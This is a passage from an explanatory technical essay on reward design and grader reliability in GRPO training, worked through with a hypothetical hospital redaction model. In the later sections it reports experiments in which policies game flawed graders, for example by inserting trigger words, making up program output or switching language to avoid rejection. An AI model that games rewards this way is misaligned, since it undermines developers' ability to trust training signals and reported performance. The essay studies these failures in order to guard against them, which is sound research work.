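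One countermeasure is to require a minimum level of usefulness. The GDPO paper describes a rule under which one reward counts only if another reaches a set level. Under such a rule, a redaction model could earn credit for catching sensitive spans only if it left at least 90% of the harmless text intact, so it would earn nothing for redacting everything.

The NVIDIA team tested such a rule on mathematics problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, nearly all answers met the limit within about 100 training steps, but correctness initially fell. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often a larger model's answers exceeded the limit. Rewarding short answers only when they were also correct raised that model's accuracy on a competition test from 53.1%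 to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Length limits have a similar weakness in redaction. A cap on the share of text the model may mask would prevent it from redacting everything, but the model could still satisfy the cap by redacting nothing, so the reward must also penalize misses heavily.

### Letting training adjust the penalty

Constrained optimisation replaces the fixed cost of a miss with a target. The developer chooses a maximum miss rate d, and training maximises

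usefulness − λ × (miss rate − d).

The multiplier λ rises while the miss rate is above d and falls while it is below d. This applies the Neyman-Pearson cap during training, with λ as the cost ratio, and requires a running estimate of the miss rate.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) combined this method with GRPO in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* and ran into the same normalisation problem. If the training code adds usefulness and penalties before normalising, the effective multiplier is λ times the penalty's standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the total, so it varies from group to group whatever λ is. Normalising usefulness and penalties separately before adding them removes that distortion.

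One test compared both versions on a driving simulator, using a 3-billion-parameter model and a target of 99% compliance with each of three safety rules. The model's combined score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.651 to 0.774 when the code normalised each part first and to 0.743 when it added the parts first. On school mathematics, where the constraints included correctness, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.7% when the code normalised first and 73.1% when it added first.

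The driving tests also included a hard constraint, which set the whole reward to zero if the model broke any safety rule. That version scored 0.612, below the starting model. Girgis and colleagues explain that a zero reward hides partial progress. A strict usefulness floor in redaction carries the same risk.

Even the best GRPO version kept the car within the drivable area in only 92.8% of the standard scenes, well short of its 99% safety target. So a hospital that trained a redactor with a 1% cap on misses couldn't assume that the finished model stayed under the cap.

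### Experiments with unequal penalties

Researchers have tried unequal penalties in several other tasks, usually with much smaller differences than redaction might need. Some researchers penalise false alarms more than misses.

*Skyra* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to detect AI-generated videos. A correct answer earned 1, calling a fake video real earned 0, and calling a real video fake earned −0.2. This accuracy reward carried 80% of the weight, and the rest encouraged the model to inspect specific parts of the video. *Skyra* penalised false alarms more because equal penalties had biased the model towards answering "fake". The paper suggests that this bias arises because one flaw is enough to show that a video is fake, while confirming that it is real requires ruling out every flaw.

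| Reward design | Accuracy | Fakes detected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms penalised more | 91.0% | 88.4% | 90.3% |
| Equal penalties | 76.2% | 99.1% | 80.7% |

The test uses equal numbers of real and fake videos, so these figures imply that equal penalties raised the false-alarm rate from about 6% to 47%. Li and colleagues treat this as a failure, which is reasonable if the two errors are about equally bad. But the miss rate fell from 11.7% to 0.9%. With this even split of videos, the version with equal penalties does less harm overall if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. If only 5% of videos were fake, that threshold would be about 71 times. If a miss were 100 times as bad, the version with equal penalties would be better in both cases.

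It is also unclear why a penalty of −0.2 had such a large effect. Each video is either real or fake, so a group can't contain both kinds of error, and normalisation should cancel most of the difference between them. The penalty could still matter relative to the inspection reward, which is at most 0.28, because it widens the reward gap between right and wrong answers on real videos from 0.80 to 0.96. Li and colleagues report one result for each design, so variation between training runs may explain part of the effect.

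In image captioning, one caption can contain many errors of different kinds, so unequal weights are less likely to be cancelled out by normalisation. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using eight rollouts per image. A separate model compared each caption with a reference caption, checked the differences against the image and assigned each error one of three severity levels. The researchers then varied the penalties for those levels and measured the average number of errors per caption on 160 test images.

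| Penalties, from mild to severe | Unsupported claims | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Penalizing severe errors twice as heavily as mild ones cut unsupported claims by 39% but increased missing facts by 88%. An unsupported claim resembles a false alarm and a missing fact resembles a miss, so this is the wrong trade-off for redaction, where misses do more harm. The weights depended only on severity, but the judging model may have rated unsupported claims as more severe than missing facts.

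In the same experiments, when the judging model gave each caption a single overall score, the captioning model learned something similar to flagging nothing. It wrote shorter captions with fewer unsupported claims but more missing facts. The team's main remedy was to score each difference separately. They also gave a neutral reward when the judge found no differences, so that a vague caption couldn't earn full marks, and penalised repeated hedging such as "possibly" or "might be".

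*Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses another kind of asymmetry. Its method, ACE, penalises wrong answers more if training has made them more likely. ACE divides the current model's probability of a wrong answer by a reference model's probability of the same answer. The reference is usually the model before training. If c is the logarithm of this ratio, ACE multiplies the wrong answer's advantage by 1 + log(1 + eᶜ). The multiplier is 1.69 if the probability hasn't changed and 3.13 if c is 2. It doesn't cancel, because ACE applies it after normalisation.

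On a mathematics test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ACE found at least one correct answer in 32 attempts 94.3% of the time, compared with 91.3% under standard GRPO. Single-attempt accuracy rose only from 73.4% to 74.2%. A version that changed the penalty only when c was positive reached 93.1% over 32 attempts, so some of the benefit may come from penalising all errors more heavily.

A redaction developer could use the same order of operations, normalising the advantages first and then multiplying those of rollouts that contain a miss. ACE's multiplier wouldn't be enough, because it depends on how training has changed the model's confidence, not on the harm an error causes. If the reference model already overlooked an unusual surname, c could stay near zero and the miss would get no extra weight. A fixed multiplier of 100 would reflect the harm, but it is far larger than the examples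 Xu and colleagues give, and they prove that even their own multipliers make the gradient noisier.

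## How models err when grading their own work

When a self-rewarding model grades its own work, it has to find items it has just overlooked, using the same parameters. Its chance of finding them depends on how much its errors in grading overlap with its errors in the original task, which the usual accuracy figures for graders don't measure.

### The conditional miss probability

The quantity that matters is the probability that the grader overlooks an item given that the policy overlooked it:

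conditional miss probability = P(both overlook the item) / P(the policy overlooks it).

The grader's overall miss rate is a different quantity because it also counts the easy items that the policy has already redacted. Suppose a set of letters contains 1,000 sensitive items and the policy misses 50. The grader, tested on all 1,000, also misses 50, so it catches 95%.

| | Grader finds | Grader overlooks | Total |
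|---|---|---|---|
| Policy redacts | 940 | 10 | 950 |
| Policy misses | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

This grader catches only 10 of the 50 items that the policy missed, so its conditional miss probability is 80%, although its overall miss rate is 5%. The other 40 items belong to shared blind spots, which are kinds of item that the model overlooks both as policy and as grader. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the grader would miss only 2.5 of the 50 on average. When one miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, the misses that escape the grader count as much as 4,000 false alarms with the shared blind spots and 250 if the errors were unrelated. An overall catch rate of 95% is consistent with both cases, and also with a grader that catches none of the policy's misses.

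When the policy and the grader have the same miss rate m, and c is the correlation between their errors (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), the formula becomes

conditional miss probability = m + c × (1 − m).

In the table, c is about 0.79. Even a correlation of 0.2 would give a conditional miss probability of 24%, nearly five times the overall miss rate.

The conditional miss probability can also rise as the policy improves. If training eliminated the 10 misses that the grader detects, the grader would detect none of the remaining 40, and the probability would reach 100% without any change in the grader. Consistent with this, Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught without an answer key fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing the answers became stronger.

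### How often models catch their own errors

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. Each model answered a question, then judged in a fresh session whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

The team also had each model judge wrong answers from all six models without revealing who wrote them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors, even after the team adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for a model's own errors. A model that accepts half of the other models' errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

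Much of this seems to come from models repeating their own mistakes. When they solved the questions again without seeing their first answers, they repeated the original error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. The 71% figure may be unusually high, because Jin and colleagues found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical questions than on general ones.

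Self-checking works better in mathematics, but it gets worse as problems get harder. In *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning*, one model wrote both a solution and the checks for it. The false acceptance rate on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 13.8% overall but rose from 1.4% at the easiest level to 30.8% at the hardest. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well three models from that year judged individual steps in difficult open-ended problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors least often in its own solutions, while Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything correct, regardless of which model wrote it.

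A model that misunderstands a task can make the same mistake in its work and in its check. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed attempts by AI agents to write engineering simulations. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's own reference calculations shared an error or an untested assumption. For instance, the model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter, then calculated the expected test results from the same misreading. The sample includes only failures, so it doesn't show how often self-checking prevents them.

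### Omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements

Most of these experiments test whether a model can recognise a wrong answer it is shown. A missed error is an omission, and the best evidence on omissions comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), an experiment with 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. One of the five error types was missing functionality, which a reviewer can find only by noticing that something isn't there.

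A fresh session of the model that wrote the material found 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the missing functions. GPT-5.4, from another developer, found 58% of the factual errors and 21% of the missing functions. Switching models therefore helped much more with wrong statements than with omissions, although Song didn't test whether the differences between error types were statistically significant.

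The experiment doesn't measure the conditional miss probability, because the omissions were deliberate. According to the run logs, the writing model planted them itself in separate sessions. Its real oversights might be harder for it to find. However, the automatic scoring may have understated the same-model results, because it compared reviews, many of them in English, with Korean descriptions.

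Redaction also differs from missing functionality in that an overlooked name is still in the letter, which could make the grader's job easier. But the name looks like the rest of the text, whereas a needless redaction leaves a visible mask that the grader can examine. Measuring the conditional miss probability for redaction would require letters in which the policy actually overlooked something and someone else found it.

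### Self-preference

Researchers studying language models as judges have paid more attention to self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a 2023 report of such a bias by Zheng and colleagues, along with several later studies. In one of these, from 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng argued that models recognise and favour text they have generated. In another from the same year, Wataoka and colleagues linked the bias to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text.

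A judge that scores its own answers highly may simply be right about them. Researchers have tried several ways to separate that from bias:

- **An independent standard.** *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted "gold" score from the score that the judge gives its own answer, so only undeserved credit counts as bias.
- **A similar model's errors.** *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. The question is the same in both cases, so its difficulty can't explain a difference.
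- **Hidden or false authorship.** Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of generated prose, which removed clues from writing style.

Chae and colleagues found that self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. After adjusting for quality and for the judges' severity, they found a slight preference for others' selections. But judges gave higher marks to selections labelled as their own and lower marks to those labelled as another's, whoever had made them.

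This seems to conflict with the medical-image results, where models favoured their own errors even though authorship was hidden, but the two studies measure different things. A model that misreads an image the same way twice will accept its own wrong answer without any preference for its own work. Hiding authorship removes the effect of labels, but a model that doesn't recognise a surname as one will still miss it when grading.

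Self-preference may also matter less in GRPO than when a grader compares its own output with another model's. The policy writes every rollout in a group, so subtracting the group mean removes any bonus that the grader gives equally to all of them. A bias that favours some rollouts over others would still be a problem. For example, if the grader favours text to which it assigns high probability, and the policy usually leaves a rare surname unmasked, the rollouts that leave it unmasked could score higher than those that mask it.

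### Position and length

The order of two outputs can sway a judge that compares them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, and all of them favoured the first answer even though the prompt warned against doing so. A developer can cancel some of this bias by showing each pair in both orders. The bias doesn't arise when the grader scores each letter separately.

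Length is harder to deal with. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that when language models rated how verbose a text was, their ratings correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. The models were rating verbosity, not quality, but other studies have found that model judges also tend to prefer longer answers. In redaction, a grader with that preference might favour letters with fewer masks because more of the text remains, which would make misses more likely to be rewarded.

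### Whether graders accept too much or too little

Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a grader more often accepts wrong outputs (over-reward) or rejects right ones (under-reward). The table compares how often several graders made each error.

| Grader | Material | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
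| Llama3.1-8B reward model | School mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| AceMath-7B reward model | School mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak model judge | Medical grading criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak model judge | Science grading criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% |

Gupta and Joshi report the MATH-500 figures from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The figures for the two reward models (networks trained to score answers) come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025). The last two rows also come from Gupta and Joshi, who took them from a study by Mahmoud and colleagues. That study used a panel of stronger models as the standard, so its rates measure disagreement with the panel rather than with a known truth.

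Gupta and Joshi conclude that model-based graders usually err towards accepting wrong answers, while programs that compare an answer with a key usually err towards rejecting correct ones. For instance, a program may not recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar format. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and that this share rose as the models producing the answers became stronger.

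AceMath-7B looks like the better type of grader when missed errors do much more harm than false alarms, because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. But the researchers made the wrong answers for that test by changing numbers in correct ones. Such errors may be easier to spot than the plausible mistakes models make themselves, so the 2.0% could be too low for real outputs.

These rates also combine all kinds of wrong output. A redacted letter can be wrong because of a miss or a false alarm, and a grader may be much better at catching one than the other. A strict grader that rejects letters mainly for needless masks would have a low over-reward rate on a test set full of false alarms, yet it could still approve most letters with misses. A developer would need a separate over-reward rate for letters with misses, preferably the policy's own.

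### Nine judges with about two independent votes

Asking more models seems an obvious remedy, but it works well only if their errors differ. Kohli gave the nine judges 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts that into a number of independent votes:

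9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

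Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. That doesn't seem to explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, it had 1.99 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step on the sentence pairs reduced the number of independent votes from 2.18 to 1.94.

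The panel included older models such as GPT-4o, but newer ones have a similar problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that frontier judges were more accurate than open-weight ones on a standard test of judging, but shared more of their remaining errors. The average correlation between judges from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. Combining frontier and open-weight judges added more independent evidence, though it didn't always give the most accurate majority vote.

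If a correlation of 0.39 carried over to redaction, a grader with a 5% overall miss rate would overlook about 42% of the items missed by a policy with the same miss rate. This estimate is for two different models, and a model grading itself would probably do worse. In Song's experiment, two fresh sessions of the same model shared 52% of their findings on average, while sessions of different models shared about 41%.

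Agreement among a model's own rollouts can be misleading. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 ten times on each task, drawing the tasks from banking, law and consulting. When all ten rollouts gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one had the correct answer in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was correct in only 47%. A reward based on majority agreement would therefore have reinforced many wrong answers and penalised some right ones.

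### When checking is easier than producing

The main argument for self-grading is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. For example, solving an equation may take many steps, while checking a proposed solution only requires substituting it into the equation. A model could therefore be a useful grader even on problems it often gets wrong.

When a model grades its own redactions, it can check for false alarms more easily than for misses. To check a mask, it examines one span and decides whether the text was sensitive. To confirm that it missed nothing in a letter, it has to search the whole letter again, which is the task it started with. Self-grading might therefore discourage false alarms more effectively than misses, even though misses do more harm.

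Reviewing work in a new session doesn't seem to change much. Song scored reviews by combining the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6% and reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A second review in the original session scored only 21.7%. In the medical-image study, grading an answer by solving the question again increased false acceptance from about 73% to 90%.

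Asking the model a narrower question helped more. Jin and colleagues' procedure, MirageCheck, rechecks answers that the model has already accepted. The model first produces a rival answer and identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the two. In a separate session, it examines the image for that detail without seeing either answer. In a final session, it keeps the original answer only if the observation favours it over the rival. MirageCheck reduced false acceptance to 39.5%. It averaged 61.2% across the rates of accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, compared with 57.8% for the best competing method.

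A similar check for redaction might ask the grader whether "Baker" in a particular sentence is a surname or an occupation, but this would help only if something had already singled out the word. A program could generate a question for every capitalised word and every number, so that the grader wouldn't have to notice them itself. The grader could still misclassify an unfamiliar surname, and it would never be asked about a sensitive detail written in lower-case words.

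Zhang and colleagues used fresh sessions to check the rollouts. One session investigates points on which the rollouts disagree. Another tries to disprove the points on which they agree, and compares the outputs with the instructions to find requirements that every rollout missed. Short checklists describe common failures and how to test for them. A third session weighs the findings and decides what to revise.

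All the sessions used the same model as the original rollouts. Even so, average scores over five benchmarks were 6.2 points higher than for a single rollout with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 points higher with Claude Opus 4.8. When the system could only choose among existing rollouts, the gains were 4.4 and 4.1 points. Without the procedure and guides, the same models with the same tools gained only about half as much. This is good evidence that a model can find some of its own errors when told to look for something specific. But the scores cover whole tasks, so they don't show how many omissions it found.

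The system could also consult source files, while a redactor may have only the letter. A redaction guide could list places where models often overlook names, such as signatures, email addresses and file names. Playing an attacker would change the task from finding sensitive spans to identifying the patient from the remaining text. That might expose combinations of harmless-looking details, such as a rare job and a small town, that a search for names would miss.

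Another option is to run several checks and reject the output if any of them finds a flaw, as *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* proposes for mathematical solutions. This suits tasks where missed errors do much more harm than false alarms. If a model detects a leaked phone number in half of its independent checks, five checks will catch it 97% of the time. But if each check also wrongly rejects 10% of clean letters, again independently, five checks will reject 41% of them. And if the model never identifies a particular surname as a name, extra checks won't help.

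Developers can also train the checking skill itself. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduced RISE, which trains a model to solve problems and verify its own solutions at the same time, because models often fail to check their own work reliably. RISE uses rewards from tasks with checkable answers, so a hospital using it for redaction would need at least some letters with trustworthy labels.

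## How wrong rewards change what is learned

A grader that sometimes rewards wrong outputs can still improve a model if it rewards right outputs more often. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) express this condition as a formula for GRPO. The formula treats all wrong outputs alike, so a grader that catches most false alarms but few misses can meet the condition even when training with it makes misses more common.

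### The Youden index

The formula depends on the Youden index, J, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

J = share of right outputs the grader accepts − share of wrong outputs it accepts.

J equals 1 minus the under-reward rate minus the over-reward rate. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a grader that flips a coin, and negative for a grader that accepts wrong outputs more often than right ones.

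Suppose the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the grader accepts a share a of right outputs and b of wrong ones, and a share p of the policy's outputs for a prompt are wrong. The mean reward is then

(1 − p) × a + p × b = a − p × J.

Right outputs earn a on average, which is p × J above the mean. Wrong outputs earn b, which is (1 − p) × J below it. The gap between them is J, and GRPO divides it by the standard deviation of the rewards:

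average advantage of right outputs − average advantage of wrong outputs = J / standard deviation.

The standard deviation is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. Wrong outputs become rarer if J is above zero and more common if it is below zero, in which case the policy unlearns the task. If J is zero, the policy only drifts randomly because of sampling. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, which leaves a gap of J, so the direction stays the same.

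With one kind of right output and one kind of wrong output, p changes at a rate of

−(learning rate) × (J / standard deviation) × p² × (1 − p)².

Rad and colleagues conclude that grading errors change how fast a policy learns but not what it eventually learns, as long as J stays above zero. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. Two exceptions matter for redaction. If p is 1, nothing changes, so a policy that never masks a certain surname can't learn to mask it. And if training also penalises drift from a reference model, as GRPO usually does, the policy settles at a compromise that depends on J, so grading errors affect the final result.

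Self-grading can produce a very low J. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) had two small Qwen models look for errors in answers to olympiad mathematics problems. When the models reported an error, they were right at least 95% of the time, but they reported one in only 9% to 13% of wrong answers. Those figures imply a J of about 0.1. GRPO training on this signal raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 0.7 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.6 for the larger. Xu and colleagues propose training only on the rejected answers, because acceptance is such weak evidence that an answer is correct. This wouldn't correct wrong answers that the grader never rejects.

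### Testing the formula on code

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They randomly flipped the unit-test verdicts at rates they controlled. Training used 10,239 problems, eight rollouts per problem and no penalty for drift. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs.

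| J | Over-reward rate | Under-reward rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of training matched the sign of J. The runs ended after 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether the noisy versions would have caught up with the clean one. The software also gave zero reward to answers that ran too long, which would have lowered the effective J further and may have contributed to the near-total failure at J = −0.1.

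Of the two runs with a J of 0.3, the one with only under-rewards left the model at 16.0%, 3.2 points above the starting point, while the one with only over-rewards left it at 14.6%, a gain of 1.8 points. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster progress without under-rewards, the opposite of what happened. The standard deviation is a better explanation. On a prompt where 87% of outputs are wrong, about the average at the start, J divided by the standard deviation is 1.55 with under-rewards alone and 0.68 with over-rewards alone. Once only 5% of outputs are wrong, the order reverses, and the values are 0.66 with under-rewards and 2.47 with over-rewards. So the experiment doesn't establish that over-rewards slow learning more for a redactor that is already right most of the time.

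Other experiments also found over-rewards more harmful. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Its average score on six benchmarks was 48.4 with clean rewards, 47.8 with 10% under-rewards and 46.8 with 10% over-rewards. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) examined agents trained in a simulator that sometimes misreports success or failure. Correcting only the false successes removed 72% to 90% of the error in the advantages, partly because false successes were 3 to 11 times as common as false failures. In another environment, though, false failures were about twice as common as false successes.

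### When the average J hides the misses

The formula assumes that the model learns from each prompt separately, so an update on one letter has no effect on another. It also assumes small update steps and uses expected values, which ignore the random variation among eight or 16 rollouts. Most importantly for redaction, it assumes that the grader accepts every kind of wrong output for a prompt at the same rate.

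That last assumption fails when the grader has a blind spot. Suppose, for illustration, that a grader accepts 85% of correctly redacted letters, 10% of letters with a false alarm and 90% of letters with a miss. It could plausibly accept letters with a miss more often than correct ones because it sometimes objects to a correct mask, and a letter with a miss has one fewer mask. Suppose also that 90% of wrong letters contain a false alarm and the rest contain a miss.

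| Output | Share accepted | J |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter | 85% | |
| Letter with a false alarm | 10% | 0.75 |
| Letter with a miss | 90% | −0.05 |
| All wrong letters together | 18% | 0.67 |

When the only possible error on a prompt is a miss, such as when it contains a single sensitive span, J is −0.05 and training favours the miss. A developer who measured only the overall J of 0.67 would not see this and would expect steady learning. At the same standard deviation, the push towards misses is one-fifteenth as strong as the push against false alarms on a harmless span. Misses might therefore hardly increase in a short run, but training would do nothing to remove them.

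Prompts that allow both errors have a related problem. If 80% of the rollouts for a letter are correct, 18% have a false alarm and 2% have a miss, the average advantages are +0.30 for correct versions, −1.37 for false alarms and +0.41 for misses. Misses are therefore reinforced most strongly per rollout on average, although J for all wrong outputs together is still 0.67. Under Rad and colleagues' equations, a rare miss could still become less likely at first, because the policy samples and so reinforces correct versions far more often.

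The overall J also falls as training reduces false alarms, leaving misses as a larger share of the remaining wrong letters. It is 0.35 when half of those letters contain misses and negative when more than about 94% do.

Accuracy could rise throughout this process. Suppose that, out of 1,000 letters, 90 have one false alarm each and 10 have one miss each. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the total cost is 1,090. If training cut the false alarms to 9 and raised the misses to 12, the number of wrong letters would fall from 100 to 21, but the cost would rise to 1,209.

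Raising the penalty for misses wouldn't fix this. On a prompt where only a miss is possible, this grader flags 10% of the versions with the miss and 15% of the correct ones. If each flag carries a penalty of 100, the version with the miss loses 10 on average and the correct version loses 15. A larger penalty widens this gap in favour of the miss, and group normalisation then cancels the increase. Weighting misses more heavily can work only if the grader flags them more often than it flags correct versions.

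### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the rewards were flipped at random, so the policy could not make a flip more or less likely. Real graders make systematic errors, which depend on the output's content. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums of decimal numbers because a program can always compute the right answer. They trained two models with a variant of GRPO and built one specific error into the grader for each run. Before training, the Qwen model answered 20.6% of the sums correctly at the first attempt, and the OLMo model 16.2%.

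| Error built into the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
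| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although rejecting half of the right answers still lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points. Over-rewarding answers that contained a trigger word did far more damage. The policies changed their answers beyond adding the rewarded word. When the word was "Certainly", they opened with it and then mostly reasoned correctly, but when it was "python", they wrote something resembling a program and made up its output.

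Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call conditional advantage. They calculate each output's advantage using the oracle reward, then average it over the outputs that contain the trigger. A negative value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be worse than the rest. They tested this with 51 three-word phrases, training a separate model for each. Both this value and the phrase's initial frequency mattered:

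- "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of outputs and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The policy ended up repeating its instructions, and its accuracy fell to 2%.
- "Let me verify" had a similar value, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs. The phrase never took hold, and accuracy reached 89%.
- "To the result" appeared in 12.1% of outputs and had a positive value, 0.27. The policy used it constantly, and accuracy levelled off at 68%.

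The first outcome was hard to predict from the initial J, which was about 0.85 because the grader accepted every right answer and, at the start, only the wrong answers containing that phrase. J then fell as the policy produced more of those wrong answers.

In another test, closer to the case of unequal costs, a grader that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low caused training to plateau. When the team allowed deviations on only one side of the right answer, the grader made fewer errors at the start, but training turned out worse, especially for OLMo. The team suggests that this pushed the model towards systematic over- or underestimation. A grader that accepts misses but not false alarms is also one-sided, and might push a redactor towards masking too little.

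A shared blind spot has both features of the harmful triggers. The policy already often leaves that kind of name unmasked, which is worse than masking it. The damage might stay confined to similar names, because learning to skip unfamiliar surnames needn't affect how a model handles phone numbers. These experiments used one simple task and errors the researchers designed, so they can't show how far the damage would spread.

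They do suggest that under-rewards are more dangerous in redaction than in arithmetic. When the grader rejected every right answer written in English, Qwen learned to avoid the rejections by answering in Chinese, and it still solved the sums. In redaction, if the grader keeps rejecting the mask on a surname as needless, the policy can avoid the rejection only by leaving the surname in place.

Wrong rewards do more harm when they push the model in the same direction on many prompts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compared two ways of corrupting the same share of rewards for one set of responses. Flipping rewards at random produced errors whose effects on the model had almost nothing in common from prompt to prompt. Flipping the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses made the errors' effects at least 30 times as consistent, and more consistent than the effects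 of the correct rewards. A grader that prefers lightly masked text would similarly push the model in one direction on every letter. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), audits usually report overall error rates without measuring whether the errors push in the same direction across prompts.

A behaviour can spread even if it earns no reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this using the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to how closely the trait is associated with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. If letters with few masks tend to score well, missed names could become more common too, even if the grader neither rewards nor penalises missed names.

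### A leaky test suite

In those experiments, researchers added the errors deliberately. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) studied errors already present in the tests for MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python exercises. MBPP has about three tests per exercise, and some wrong programs pass them all. Zhang trained one group of models on rewards from those tests and another on rewards from about 105 stricter tests per exercise. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training exercises. Zhang chose the main analyses before collecting the data.

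On exercises outside the training set, the models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher after 400 steps than those trained with the leaky tests. The upper confidence limit on this difference was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The leaky tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 points with little visible effect on ability.

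Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model that had passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. Of these, 47.6% contained real bugs. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty strict tests or invalid inputs. The interval around the 47.6% figure is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the cases cluster in a few exercises.

The over-rewards were concentrated in certain exercises, which the averages do not show. On exercises that a check before training had marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. In about 12% of the groups that earned any reward, every rewarded program failed the stricter tests, so all of the positive signal in those groups went to failing programs. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst exercises would remove about half of the over-rewards.

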